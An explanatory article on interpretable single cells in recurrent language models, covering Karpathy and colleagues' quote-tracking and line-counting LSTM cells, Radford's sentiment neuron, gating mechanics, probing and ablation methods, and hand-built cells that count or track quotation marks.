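# Interpretable units in recurrent language models: quote-tracking cells and the sentiment neuron

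## What is a recurrent language model, and what is an interpretable unit?

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one symbol at a time and, after each symbol, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. It carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. The state contains everything the network retains from the text so far, and may have a few dozen entries or a few thousand. An interpretable unit is a single entry whose value follows some property of the text that a person can name.

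Two papers made such units well known. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, reported memory cells that switched on inside quotation marks or counted down the length of a line. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a cell whose value followed whether a review was favourable. The networks were trained only to predict the next character or byte, without labels for quotations or favourable reviews.

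### Predicting the next character

A character-level model has a fixed alphabet. Karpathy and colleagues used two texts: *War and Peace*, which has 87 distinct characters, and the source code of the Linux operating system, which has 101. Each character enters the network as a vector of zeros with a single 1 in that character's position. The network outputs one score per character. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

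A byte-level model works the same way on bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. A byte has 256 possible values. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, while letters from many other alphabets take several, so for English text the two kinds of model differ little. Today's language models mostly read longer chunks, called tokens. *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of "The fat cat", which GPT-2 reads as three tokens. A byte-level network reads it as eleven symbols and has to learn from scratch that words exist.

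The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss. At each step, take the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next, and take the negative of its logarithm. Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines bits per character as the average of this quantity, with logarithms to base 2, over a test text:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_t$$

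Here $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the correct symbol at step $t$. Suppose a network has read "The c" and gives the next three characters, "a", "t" and a space, probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 in turn. The losses are 2 bits, 1 bit and 0.32 bits, and the average is about 1.11 bits per character. If it had given the "a" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that letter would have been 6.6 bits. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 256 byte values would have a loss of 8 bits at every step.

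The sentiment network reached 1.12 bits per byte on Amazon product reviews, close to the figure in the invented example. It therefore gave the byte that came next a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.46. In theory, 1.12 bits per byte is also the smallest size to which the text could be compressed using the network's predictions.

Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower this loss. Remembering earlier text lowers the loss when it improves the network's predictions. For example, a network whose state records that a quotation is open can give the closing quotation mark a reasonable probability in the right places and almost none elsewhere. The loss falls by the same amount whether the record is in one unit or spread across many, so it was an open question whether single units would hold such records.

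### The state and its gates

In the plain recurrent network, the state $h_t$ after step $t$ depends on the current input $x_t$ and the previous state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

$W$ and $V$ are matrices of learned weights that stay the same at every step, and $b$ is a vector of learned constants. The function tanh squashes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The output layer computes its predictions from $h_t$.

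This update recomputes every number in the state at every step from a mixture of the whole old state and the new input, so a value survives only if the weights rebuild it each time. Graves describes the result as a kind of amnesia. Training also suffers, because the error signal used to adjust the weights tends to shrink towards zero as it passes back through many steps, which makes it hard for the network to learn from distant inputs.

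Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get round this. It keeps a second vector, the memory $c_t$, alongside $h_t$. In the form that Karpathy and colleagues used, leaving out the constants, each step computes four vectors from the same inputs:

$$i = \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}]), \quad f = \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}])$$

$$o = \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}]), \quad g = \tanh(W_g[x_t, h_{t-1}])$$

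and then updates the memory and the visible state:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so every cell has gates of its own. The vector $g$ holds candidate new content. The forget gate $f$ has a misleading name, since a value of 1 means that the cell keeps everything and 0 means that it wipes the old value. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate goes into the cell. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell shows in $h_t$, which is all that the output layer, the next layer up and the gates at the next step receive. A cell can therefore hold a value for a long time without any effect on the predictions, until its output gate opens. (The LSTM that Graves used differs slightly here: each gate also receives the current or previous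 value of its own cell directly.)

A cell keeps its value for as long as $f = 1$ and $i = 0$. If $f = 0$ and $i = 1$, the candidate replaces it. Intermediate values of $f$ make the old value fade. For example, if the forget gate stays at 0.9 and nothing new comes in, about 12% of the original value remains after twenty characters. Because the memory update uses addition, the error signal can also travel back through an unerased cell during training without shrinking much.

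### Units, directions and distributed representations

A unit, or neuron, is one coordinate of the network's internal state. A cell is one coordinate of the memory vector $c$, so it is one kind of unit. A direction is a weighted sum of units, with one weight per unit. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

A network might store a property of the text in a local or a distributed representation. In a local representation, one unit is dedicated to the property. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, sums up the local view as "one node/one concept". In a distributed representation, the property is spread over many units, and each unit helps represent many properties.

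A network with two units shows the difference between local and distributed storage. Let A be 1 inside a quotation and −1 outside, and let B be the same for brackets. A local network could store A in unit 1 and B in unit 2. A distributed one could store (A + B)/2 in unit 1 and (A − B)/2 in unit 2. Unit 1 of the distributed network would then be 1 inside both a quotation and a bracket, −1 inside neither, and 0 inside only one of them, which is not a property anyone would think to name. The two units still add up to A, and unit 1 minus unit 2 is B. The output layer forms weighted sums of units, so it can use either arrangement equally well.

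The training loss does not favour units that a person could read individually, and Elman gave reasons to expect meaning to be spread across many units instead. He argued that a fixed set of units with one meaning each is a poor fit for the open-endedness of language, whereas patterns over many units offer a far larger and finer space. In an earlier paper, *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), he had written that the activation of an individual node "may be uninterpretable in isolation". The LSTM gave some reason to hope for readable units, because a cell with its own gates is well suited to a property that is set, kept and erased on its own timetable. But the architecture only permits such cells, and it was quite possible that training on real text would never produce them.

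### Watching, probing and overwriting

The simplest way to find out what a cell tracks is to run the trained network over text it did not train on, record the cell's value after every character, and colour each character by that value. Karpathy and colleagues used tanh(c), with red for −1 and blue for +1. A cell that turns blue at every opening quotation mark and back at every closing one is a good candidate for a quote-tracking cell, but this pattern is not proof. Anyone who looks through hundreds of cells will find a few that seem to follow something for a page or so, and a cell may follow quotation marks in one novel because it follows something else that tends to occur in dialogue.

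A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's state to test what information can be read from that state as a whole. Radford and colleagues ran each text through their finished network, took the values of all 4,096 cells after the last byte, applied tanh, and fitted a logistic regression to labelled examples. For positive and negative reviews, such a probe estimates the probability of a positive label as $\sigma(w \cdot s + b)$, where $s$ is the vector of cell values, $w$ a vector of 4,096 learned weights and $b$ a constant. The vector $w$ is a direction in the sense above. For text classification they added an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero and so reveals any single unit that carries most of the information. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not that the network uses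 it to predict the next byte.

Ablation tests what a part of the network contributes by removing it, or fixing it at a neutral value, and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) ablated whole layers. They trained a five-layer character model on Wikipedia, with every layer connected to the output, then set one layer's contribution to the output to zero and measured the rise in bits per character. Removing the top layer's contribution caused the largest rise, and removing the bottom layer's caused the second largest. Without the bottom layer's contribution, the network soon generated strings of rare symbols, while removing the top layer's led it to generate word-length strings of plausible syllables that were mostly not words.

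They also warned against reading too much into this, since the layers probably do not contribute independently. One layer may add a strong bias that another cancels. Setting a single cell to zero raises the same difficulty. If the cell's value is normally 0.8, zero is not neutral, and part of the damage will come from the new value being unusual.

Overwriting sets a cell to a chosen value instead of deleting it. Radford and colleagues held one cell at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated reviews, and checked whether the tone of the reviews changed to match. Ablation and overwriting can give different results. If a network stores a property in two places, forcing one copy to a new value could change the text even though deleting that copy has very little effect.

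### What researchers had looked for before 2015

Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had been examining the internals of small recurrent networks since the late 1980s. His simple recurrent network copies the hidden units' activations into a set of "context" units after each step and feeds them back in at the next. In his 1990 paper, he trained one with two hidden units to predict the next bit in a stream of 3,000, in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). After 600 passes, its error dropped at the predictable bits and stayed high elsewhere. Both hidden units were interpretable, with one strongly active when the input repeated the same bit and the other when the bits alternated.

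Elman stopped analysing units one by one in his larger experiments. He trained one network, with 150 hidden units, to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences built from 29 words. He then averaged the activations of all the hidden units for each word over its occurrences and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated verbs from nouns, and within the nouns, animate from inanimate and, among the animate, human from non-human. Tony Plate pointed out that averaging could produce such groups even in an untrained network, because words of the same category appear in similar contexts. Elman then clustered all of the more than 27,000 occurrences individually and found none in a branch belonging to another word.

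The 1991 study is closer to the later work on quotation marks because the network must hold information over a stretch of irrelevant text. The sentences had relative clauses, and the network had 70 hidden units. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the number of the first noun determines the form of the main verb, but an identical clause separates them. Elman expected the interesting dimensions to span multiple units, so he used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden patterns vary most. Along the second of these directions, the paths for the two sentences stayed apart until the main verb arrived and then converged, so the network held "singular" or "plural" along this direction for as long as it was needed.

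Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained Elman's architecture on strings from a small artificial grammar. They also clustered whole hidden-layer patterns and found that the patterns encoded the path taken through the grammar so far.

All of these networks were tiny, and their languages were invented. Hermans and Schrauwen studied how a network of about 4.9 million parameters closed parentheses, using a Wikipedia corpus of 1.4 billion characters. They plotted each layer's contribution to the score for the closing parenthesis as the network read a passage with 296 characters between the two marks. The top layer's contribution rose at the opening mark, stayed high throughout, and fell immediately after the close. The network could not have memorised bracketed phrases of this length, because it was trained on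 sequences of only 250 characters. Hermans and Schrauwen compared the behaviour to a nearly stable state into which the network settles.

The memory had odd gaps. A full stop inside the parentheses usually erased it, though a point in an abbreviation such as "e.g." did not. A parenthesis that opened a sentence had no effect on it, and the network could not handle nested parentheses. In a further test, each network continued 2,000 passages that ended in an opening parenthesis. A run failed if the network did not write a closing parenthesis within 500 characters or wrote a second opening parenthesis first. The five-layer network with every layer connected to the output failed in 12% of runs, a version with only the top layer connected failed in 16%, and a single-layer network of similar size failed in 28%.

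This is good evidence that a recurrent network trained on real text can keep track of a bracket for hundreds of characters. It doesn't show where in the layer the bracket is stored, because the layer contributes to each output score through a weighted sum over all 706 of its units. Karpathy and colleagues named the study as the closest to their own. They observed that anyone can set a network's weights by hand so that one cell tracks whether the text is inside a quoted string, but that to their knowledge nobody had yet shown such a cell in a network trained on real data.

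## Which cells did Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei find, and how?

Karpathy (2015) first showed the cells in a blog post dated 21 May, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He released code for training character-level LSTMs and printed samples from networks trained on Shakespeare, Wikipedia, an algebraic geometry textbook and the Linux source code. Towards the end of the post, he coloured passages of text by the value of single neurons. The paper with Justin Johnson, his labmate at Stanford, and Li Fei-Fei followed in June. It covers smaller networks and smaller texts, and adds measurements of how far back in the text the networks use information.

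### Four neurons in a Wikipedia model

Karpathy trained an LSTM on the first 96 megabytes of a 100-megabyte file of raw Wikipedia and kept the rest for validation. The file contains web addresses and markup as well as prose, with links to other articles in double square brackets. He ran the network on the held-out text, printed under each character its five most likely guesses for the next one, and coloured the text by the activation of one neuron at a time.

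One neuron had high values inside web addresses and low values elsewhere. Another had high values inside double square brackets, but only after the second opening bracket, and Karpathy supposed that some other neuron counted the brackets. A third changed roughly linearly from the opening brackets to the closing ones, so its value gave a position between the brackets. A fourth dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www", which might help the network predict whether another "w" or the rest of the address comes next.

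Karpathy called these interpretations "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is "a huge, high-dimensional and largely distributed representation". A neuron with high activation inside web addresses may be one of dozens that partly track them, and a picture of one neuron doesn't show the others. He also picked these four neurons because they looked interesting, and added that many others did not.

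Karpathy estimated the proportion of interpretable cells only once, alongside a second set of pictures in which he coloured text by the activity of single memory cells. He wrote that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, while a large portion did nothing he could interpret. He did not explain how he counted, and the paper does not repeat the figure, so it is best read as his impression after looking through a lot of coloured text. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presented a tool for this kind of inspection and described the results of earlier studies as "some interpretable patterns but also significant noise".

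### Two texts and a grid of networks

Karpathy and colleagues chose one text with little formal structure and one with a lot. The first was *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters of almost pure English prose. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel, whose files they shuffled and joined into a text of 6,206,996 characters. They trained on 80% of the novel and 90% of the code and split the rest equally between validation and testing, which left roughly 300,000 test characters from each.

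They trained LSTMs, plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) on each text. A GRU is a simplified LSTM with two gates and no separate memory vector. Its update gate sets how much of the state to replace at each step, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the replacement.

Each kind of network had one, two or three layers and came in four sizes. The one-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, which gave them about 50,000, 130,000, 400,000 or 1.3 million parameters respectively. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei chose the widths of the other networks so that all networks in a size class had about the same number of parameters. The parameter count implies that a three-layer LSTM in the largest class had about 240 cells in each layer. During training, the error signal passed back over at most 100 characters.

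Two layers usually beat one, and a third gave mixed results. LSTMs and GRUs scored about equally, and both did much better than plain recurrent networks.

### The five cells

Karpathy and colleagues then took the best LSTM for each text and coloured passages by tanh(*c*), one cell at a time. In the novel, one cell starts each line at a high value, which decays slowly with each character until the next line break. Lines in the file are about 70 characters long, so the cell's value roughly indicates how soon the next break is due. Another cell turns on inside quotation marks and, in one case, stays on for about 230 characters.

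Similar cells respond to features of the kernel code. One comes on inside the parentheses after "if", which hold the condition to test in C. Another comes on inside strings and comments, which hold ordinary text. A third takes stronger values as the indentation of a block of code increases. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Stanford course lecture by Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025), still uses these pictures, with labels such as "quote detection cell" and "code depth cell".

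The blog's Wikipedia pictures were coloured by each cell's output *h* instead of its memory *c*. The neuron that was inactive outside web addresses may therefore have cleared its memory there, or a closed output gate may have hidden what the memory held. Colouring by tanh(*c*) removes this ambiguity.

The pictures are evidence that a cell's value correlates with a property of the text in the passages shown. Browne (2017), who redrew part of the figure, reproduces the two passages from the novel. The quote cell's passage is a conversation between Chichagov and Kutuzov, with two quotations separated by some narration. A reader can't tell from this passage what the cell does when a speech runs over several paragraphs, or whether it sometimes stays on after a quotation ends.

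Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells as tracking these properties reliably, but they give no measure of reliability, such as the share of characters at which the quote cell's value correctly shows whether the text is inside a quotation. They also did not ablate or overwrite any cell. If they had fixed the quote cell at a neutral value, the network might have stopped closing its quotations, or it might have carried on much as before, using the same information from other cells. This experiment would have been fairly easy to run, and its absence is the main gap in the paper's case for single cells. On his Stanford web page, Karpathy describes the comparison with models of limited memory as the paper's subject, then lists the cells among "some fun results".

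### How the gates behaved

Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was close to fully open or fully closed across the test set. They called a gate right-saturated when its value was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1.

Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. The cells they control hardly ever lose their contents and add up whatever the input gate lets in. Karpathy and colleagues call them "nearly perfect integrators". They found no cell whose forget gate was consistently near zero, which would have made the cell depend only on the current step. No output gate was consistently open or shut.

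Gates in the second and third layers spent most of their time near 0 or 1, whereas first-layer gates mostly took values in between. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei saw this in all of their models and "struggle to explain" it. In the GRU's first layer, the update gate almost never fell low enough to preserve the old state, and the reset gate almost never rose high enough to pass it on in full. They took this as a sign that the layer hardly uses its previous state.

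These figures cover all the gates, so they avoid the selection problem. They are good evidence that an LSTM trained on ordinary text by ordinary methods learns to hold values for long periods, which had been in doubt. Karpathy and colleagues do not say whether the five cells in the pictures are among the integrators.

### Against a model that sees only twenty characters

An *n*-gram model, as they use the term, records how often each character followed each string of *n* characters in the training text. When a string is too rare for its counts to be useful, a smoothing rule falls back on shorter strings. The model cannot use text more than *n* characters back, so a recurrent network that does better than a 20-gram model may be using more distant text.

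| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| *n*-gram, 1 previous character | 2.399 | 2.702 |
| *n*-gram, 5 previous characters | 1.232 | 1.097 |
| *n*-gram, 9 previous characters | 1.194 | 0.933 |
| *n*-gram, 20 previous characters | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best plain recurrent network | 1.239 | 1.116 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The numbers are average losses on the test text, so lower is better. Karpathy and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but it is almost certainly *e*, since 2.399 bits would be implausibly low for a model that predicts English from only the previous character. If so, a loss of 1.077 is about 1.55 bits per character.

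For the novel, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei compare 1.077 for a GRU with 1.195 for the 20-gram model. For the code, they compare 0.84 for an LSTM with 0.889 for the 20-gram model, although a GRU did slightly better than the LSTM. The 20-gram model takes up 3 gigabytes on disk, and their largest recurrent networks take up 11 megabytes.

The advantage is not large, and on kernel code only the two- and three-layer LSTMs and GRUs in the largest size class beat the 20-gram model. Plain recurrent networks, which have no reported results in that class, lost to the 20-gram model on both texts, and on the code they lost even to the table with five characters of context. Being able in theory to carry information from any distance was evidently not enough to beat a model with a fixed context.

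Karpathy and colleagues call the comparison "weak evidence" for long memory. The smoothing rule was designed for words and may work poorly on characters. A network could also beat the *n*-gram table without any long memory, by making better use of the last ten characters. On the novel, *n*-gram scores stop improving after about seven characters, probably because longer strings seldom recur in a book of that length, so a network has room to do better at short range.

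They therefore compared the models on single characters. For each character, they averaged the probability that each model gave it at the places where it occurred, then listed the ten characters on which each model had its largest advantage. On kernel code, the LSTM's ten include both braces, the closing parenthesis and square bracket, the tab, the space and the semicolon, according to the chart in the 2016 workshop version of their paper. The 20-gram model did better on various capital letters and digits. For the novel, the LSTM's list begins with the line break, the space and the quotation mark. Some of the other entries look like noise. The LSTM did better on the digits 7 and 8 and the 20-gram model on 2, 9, 5 and 0, as one would expect of characters that are rare in a novel.

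This is the closest the paper comes to connecting the cells to the network's behaviour. When line breaks come every 70 characters, a model with a memory of 20 characters can't see the previous one. A cell that decays steadily after each line break would give a network the information it needs to predict the next. Karpathy and colleagues say that the cell seems well tuned to the task. But the comparison measures the whole network's advantage on line breaks, and other cells could be responsible for most of it.

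### Closing braces at different distances

Closing braces are a harder test because blocks of C code, which begin and end with braces, can contain other blocks, and the two braces of a pair may be hundreds of characters apart. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test text by their distance from the matching opening brace. For each group, they calculated the average probability that the LSTM gave to the closing brace, and did the same for the 20-gram model.

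For pairs at most 20 characters apart, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that distance, the 20-gram model's input no longer includes the opening brace, and its score stays roughly constant at the level of guessing from nearby text. The LSTM's lead over this baseline grew until the braces were about 60 characters apart. The two versions of the paper differ on what happens at longer distances. In one, the lead "slowly decays". In the 2016 workshop version, it stays about level, and Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may have trouble keeping track of braces more than about 60 characters apart.

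On either description, the network uses information from well over 20 characters back, which is the paper's best-supported result about memory. It is less clear what that information is. Kernel programmers indent the body of a block, so a cell that tracks indentation would help predict the closing brace even if the network did not store the opening one.

This reach seems to have grown during training. Over the first three passes through the text, Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM's predictions with those of small non-recurrent networks that see only the last one, two, three or four characters. The LSTM's predictions were at first most like those of the one-character network, then the two-character network, and so on up to four. In the blog post, samples from a network in training on *War and Peace* changed in a similar order. After 100 training steps it wrote jumbles of letters with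 spaces in them. Quotation marks and full stops began to appear in sensible places by step 300, common short words by step 500, and properly spelled names and longer words by about step 2,000. Both observations fit the authors' guess that the quote cell formed on short quotations and then went on working for longer ones.

### The errors that remained

The last part of the paper sorts the LSTM's mistakes on *War and Peace*. A character counts as an error if the network gave it a probability below 0.5. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on 330,000 test characters, or 42%. Karpathy and colleagues then removed the errors in stages, each time using what they call an oracle, a rule that removes every remaining error of one type, as if the LSTM no longer had that weakness.

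The first oracle removed any error that an *n*-gram model with one to nine characters of context would have avoided. These errors made up 18% of the total, so the network was not making full use of even the most recent characters. Another 6% fell in words that had already appeared in the recent text. If the network failed to predict "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed on nearly the same letters the second time, although the first mention should have made the second much easier to predict. Words that were rare in the training text accounted for 9%. The largest group, 37%, came right after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, where the network has to choose a new word. The remaining 30% or so were punctuation errors and errors with no clear pattern.

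Karpathy and colleagues point out that the shares depend on the order in which the oracles are applied. An error that either a short context or a longer memory could have fixed counts as an *n*-gram error because the *n*-gram oracle came first.

They repeated the exercise with the best LSTM from the smallest size class, which has 50,000 parameters. It made 184,000 errors, about 44,000 more than the large one, and 36,000 of the extra errors were of the *n*-gram type. Making the network 26 times larger had therefore mostly improved predictions that depend on the last few characters, and had barely reduced the other types of error. Karpathy and colleagues inferred that it "might be necessary to develop new architectural improvements" and not only to scale up the basic model. For repeated words, they suggested a network that can attend to its recent history while making a prediction.

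There were reasons for caution about this at the time. Both networks learned from the same 2.6 million characters, and a larger network cannot learn words that rarely appear in its training text. Karpathy and colleagues proposed training on more text to fix the rare-word errors. The blog post also contains a contrary observation. A network trained on the algebra textbook sometimes opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. Karpathy attributed this to the distance between the two commands and noted that such mistakes became less common with larger and better models.

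Later developments supported half of the inference. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, drops the recurrent state and uses attention to access earlier text directly. Karpathy had described attention in the blog post as the most interesting recent innovation in neural network architecture. Fei-Fei and colleagues now present recurrent networks as pre-transformer models, and say one disadvantage is that information from many steps back is difficult to access in practice.

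The doubt about scale has held up much less well. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the largest network in the 2015 grid, and models of that size improved at far more than short-range prediction. Recurrent networks gained from scale too. Radford and colleagues found their sentiment cell in a recurrent network with 4,096 cells and much more text to learn from, and the last nine characters of a review usually don't reveal its tone. Because architecture, size and training data all changed together, it is unclear how much a larger LSTM alone would have improved the results on *War and Peace*.

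## How can a single cell remember a quotation mark or count characters?

The LSTM update is simple enough that both kinds of cell can be set up by hand. Karpathy and colleagues called writing weights for a quote cell "a simple exercise" and left it to the reader. The weights below are illustrative, not taken from trained networks, which probably do the same work less tidily and may use several cells.

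### A cell that flips at every quotation mark

In a plain text file, the same character often opens and closes a quotation, so a cell that tracks quotations has to switch to the opposite state at each quotation mark.

Let the cell hold −1 outside a quotation and +1 inside one. Let $x$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and set

$$f = \sigma(10 - 20x), \quad i = \sigma(-10 + 20x), \quad g = \tanh(-5h_{t-1})$$

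with the output gate close to 1, so that $h_t$ is about $\tanh(c_t)$. On an ordinary character, $f$ is 0.99995 and $i$ is 0.00005, so the cell keeps its value. On a quotation mark the two gates swap, and the candidate $g$ replaces the old value. Because of the minus sign in its formula, $g$ always has the opposite sign to the cell's current value. The cell can be traced through the text *I said "no" twice*:

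| Text read | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | −1.000 |
| *I said* and a space | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.999 | −0.999 |
| opening mark | 0.000 | 1.000 | +0.999 | +0.999 |
| *no* | 1.000 | 0.000 | −0.999 | +0.999 |
| closing mark | 0.000 | 1.000 | −0.999 | −0.999 |
| a space and *twice* | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.999 | −0.998 |

A single unit of a plain recurrent network can't track quotation marks. Its new value depends on a weighted sum of the input and its old value, and the weight on the old value is the same for every character. That weight would have to be positive to keep the unit's sign on ordinary characters and negative to reverse it at a mark. An LSTM avoids this problem because its gates multiply the memory, so the input can control what happens to the old value.

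The cell keeps its value for a long time only if its gates are almost fully saturated. On each ordinary character inside a quotation, the forget gate removes 0.0045% of the cell's value, and the input gate adds about the same amount with the opposite sign. Together they reduce the value by about 0.009% per character, or about 2% over 230 characters.

If the weights are 5 and 10 instead of 10 and 20, $f$ is 0.9933 on ordinary characters and $i$ is 0.0067. The cell loses about 0.013 per character at first and falls from 0.99 to about 0.09 after 100 characters. A closing mark at that point would take it only to about −0.42, because the candidate depends on the faded value. After 230 characters the cell would hold less than 0.001. Halving the weights makes the leak about 147 times larger because σ approaches its limits exponentially.

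This cell is unrealistic in two ways. It needs an output gate that stays open, because $g$ depends on $h$, and Karpathy and colleagues found no output gate that was consistently open. It also has no way to recover from a mistake. Novels often put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph of a long speech and a closing mark only at the end. A cell that flips at every mark would turn off at the second paragraph and on again at the third. If the speech had an even number of paragraphs, the cell would then be on outside quotations and off inside them in the text that followed. A trained network could use the line break to correct this.

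### A cell that counts down a line

For the line counter, let $x$ be 1 at a line break and 0 otherwise, and set

$$f = \sigma(10 - 20x), \quad i = \sigma(10), \quad g = \tanh(5x - 0.0286)$$

The input gate is always open. At a line break the forget gate closes, and the cell takes the value of $g$, almost exactly +1. On any other character the forget gate is open and $g$ is −0.0286, or −2/70, so the cell goes down by 2/70 with each character. It reaches 0 after 35 characters and −1 after 70. Unlike in the quote cell, the gates and $g$ do not need to depend on the cell's current value.

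The output layer then needs only a negative weight on this cell. Suppose the score for a line break is $-20h - 13$, where $h$ is $\tanh(c)$, and suppose the exponentials of all the other characters' scores add up to 1. The probability of a line break is then $\sigma(-20h - 13)$:

| Characters since the last break | $c$ | $h$ | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000002 |
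| 50 | −0.43 | −0.40 | 0.007 |
| 60 | −0.71 | −0.61 | 0.32 |
| 65 | −0.86 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
| 70 | −1.00 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

In real text, lines break between words, so the network must combine the count with evidence that a word has just ended. The output layer can do this by adding the contributions of different cells. If other cells lower the line-break score by 10 in the middle of a word, the odds of a break there fall by a factor of about 22,000, even late in the line.

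The picture in the paper shows only that the cell's value starts high and slowly decays. A forget gate fixed at 0.97 would also produce a decay, from 1 to about 0.12 over 70 characters, without any subtraction. Such a cell would be less useful near the end of the line, where position matters most, because its value would fall by only 0.04 between the 60th and 70th characters, compared with 0.29 for the subtracting cell.

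### How training on 100 characters produced a memory of 230

Training computes the error signal by working backwards through the steps of the text. Doing this for a whole book would take far too much storage, so people cut the text into chunks, usually with truncated backpropagation through time. As *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) describes it, the error signal stops at the boundary between chunks, but the network's state carries over from one chunk to the next.

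Karpathy and colleagues trained on chunks of 100 characters. Their figure shows a quotation of about 230 characters, so its opening mark is at least two chunks before its closing one. During training, an error at the end of a quotation this long could not have changed how the network handled its beginning. Yet the cell stayed on throughout. They hypothesize that such cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then "appropriately generalize to longer sequences".

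The hand-built cell shows why this is plausible. The network applies the same weights at every character, and the rule "keep the value unless there is a mark" does not depend on how long the quotation has lasted. A network that has learned this rule from quotations of 40 or 80 characters will still apply it at the 200th character, and only the leak limits how long the cell can hold its value. A cell of the same design that lost 10% of its value over 100 characters would lose about 22% over 230, and its sign would still be easy to read.

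Carrying the state over may also have helped. If a chunk begins in the middle of a long quotation, the cell is already on. The error at the closing mark can't reach the opening mark, but it can still train the network to keep the cell on within the chunk and use its value at the end. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) offers some support for this, based on modern recurrent models trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Truncated backpropagation helped these models run well beyond their training length, and did about as well as another method that passes the state between sequences. The paper concludes that models need to be trained on the range of states they can reach, not necessarily on long sequences.

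A network can learn from short examples only if its training data contains them. *Training recurrent networks online without backtracking* (2015) used strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, in which the two halves were typically further apart than the truncation limit. Truncated backpropagation failed to learn the full relation between the halves. In the resulting model, the two numbers were nearly independent, although it presumably still learned the short strings. *War and Peace* has plenty of short quotations, so this failure is consistent with the hypothesis that the cell learned from them. This remains a hypothesis because Karpathy and colleagues did not train a network on text without short quotations, or track the cell during training.

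### What kinds of counting are possible

Tracking quotation marks or position in a line is much easier than counting without a limit. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, needs only two states to track straight quotation marks and about seventy to track position in a line. It can't recognise all strings of *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s (aⁿbⁿ), a standard test of counting, because *n* can always exceed the number of states.

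Gers and Schmidhuber (2001) reported in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that LSTMs could learn both kinds of language from examples, including the context-sensitive language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters. They believed that no recurrent network had learned a context-sensitive language before. Rodríguez (2001) found in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* that plain recurrent networks can count too, but the LSTMs went much further beyond their training examples.

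Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, examined how networks with only two memory cells handled aⁿbⁿcⁿ. After training on *n* up to 10, the networks handled values up to 28 on average and 52 in the best case. Training on *n* up to 40 gave perfect results up to 500, the longest strings tested. With the Kalman filter, a training algorithm that takes more computation, one network trained on *n* up to 10 reached 10,000. In general, one cell went up with each *a* and down with each *b*, and the other did the same for *b* and *c*. So single cells do learn to count in small networks trained on invented languages, though the gates in these networks also had direct access to the memory through peephole connections.

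*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) explains why the LSTM is good at counting. In theory a recurrent network can compute anything a computer can, but the classic proof relies on storing an unlimited amount of information in the digits of a single number. A 32-bit number can hold only about 15 symbols this way. When precision is limited and the network performs one step of computation per symbol, its architecture affects what it can compute.

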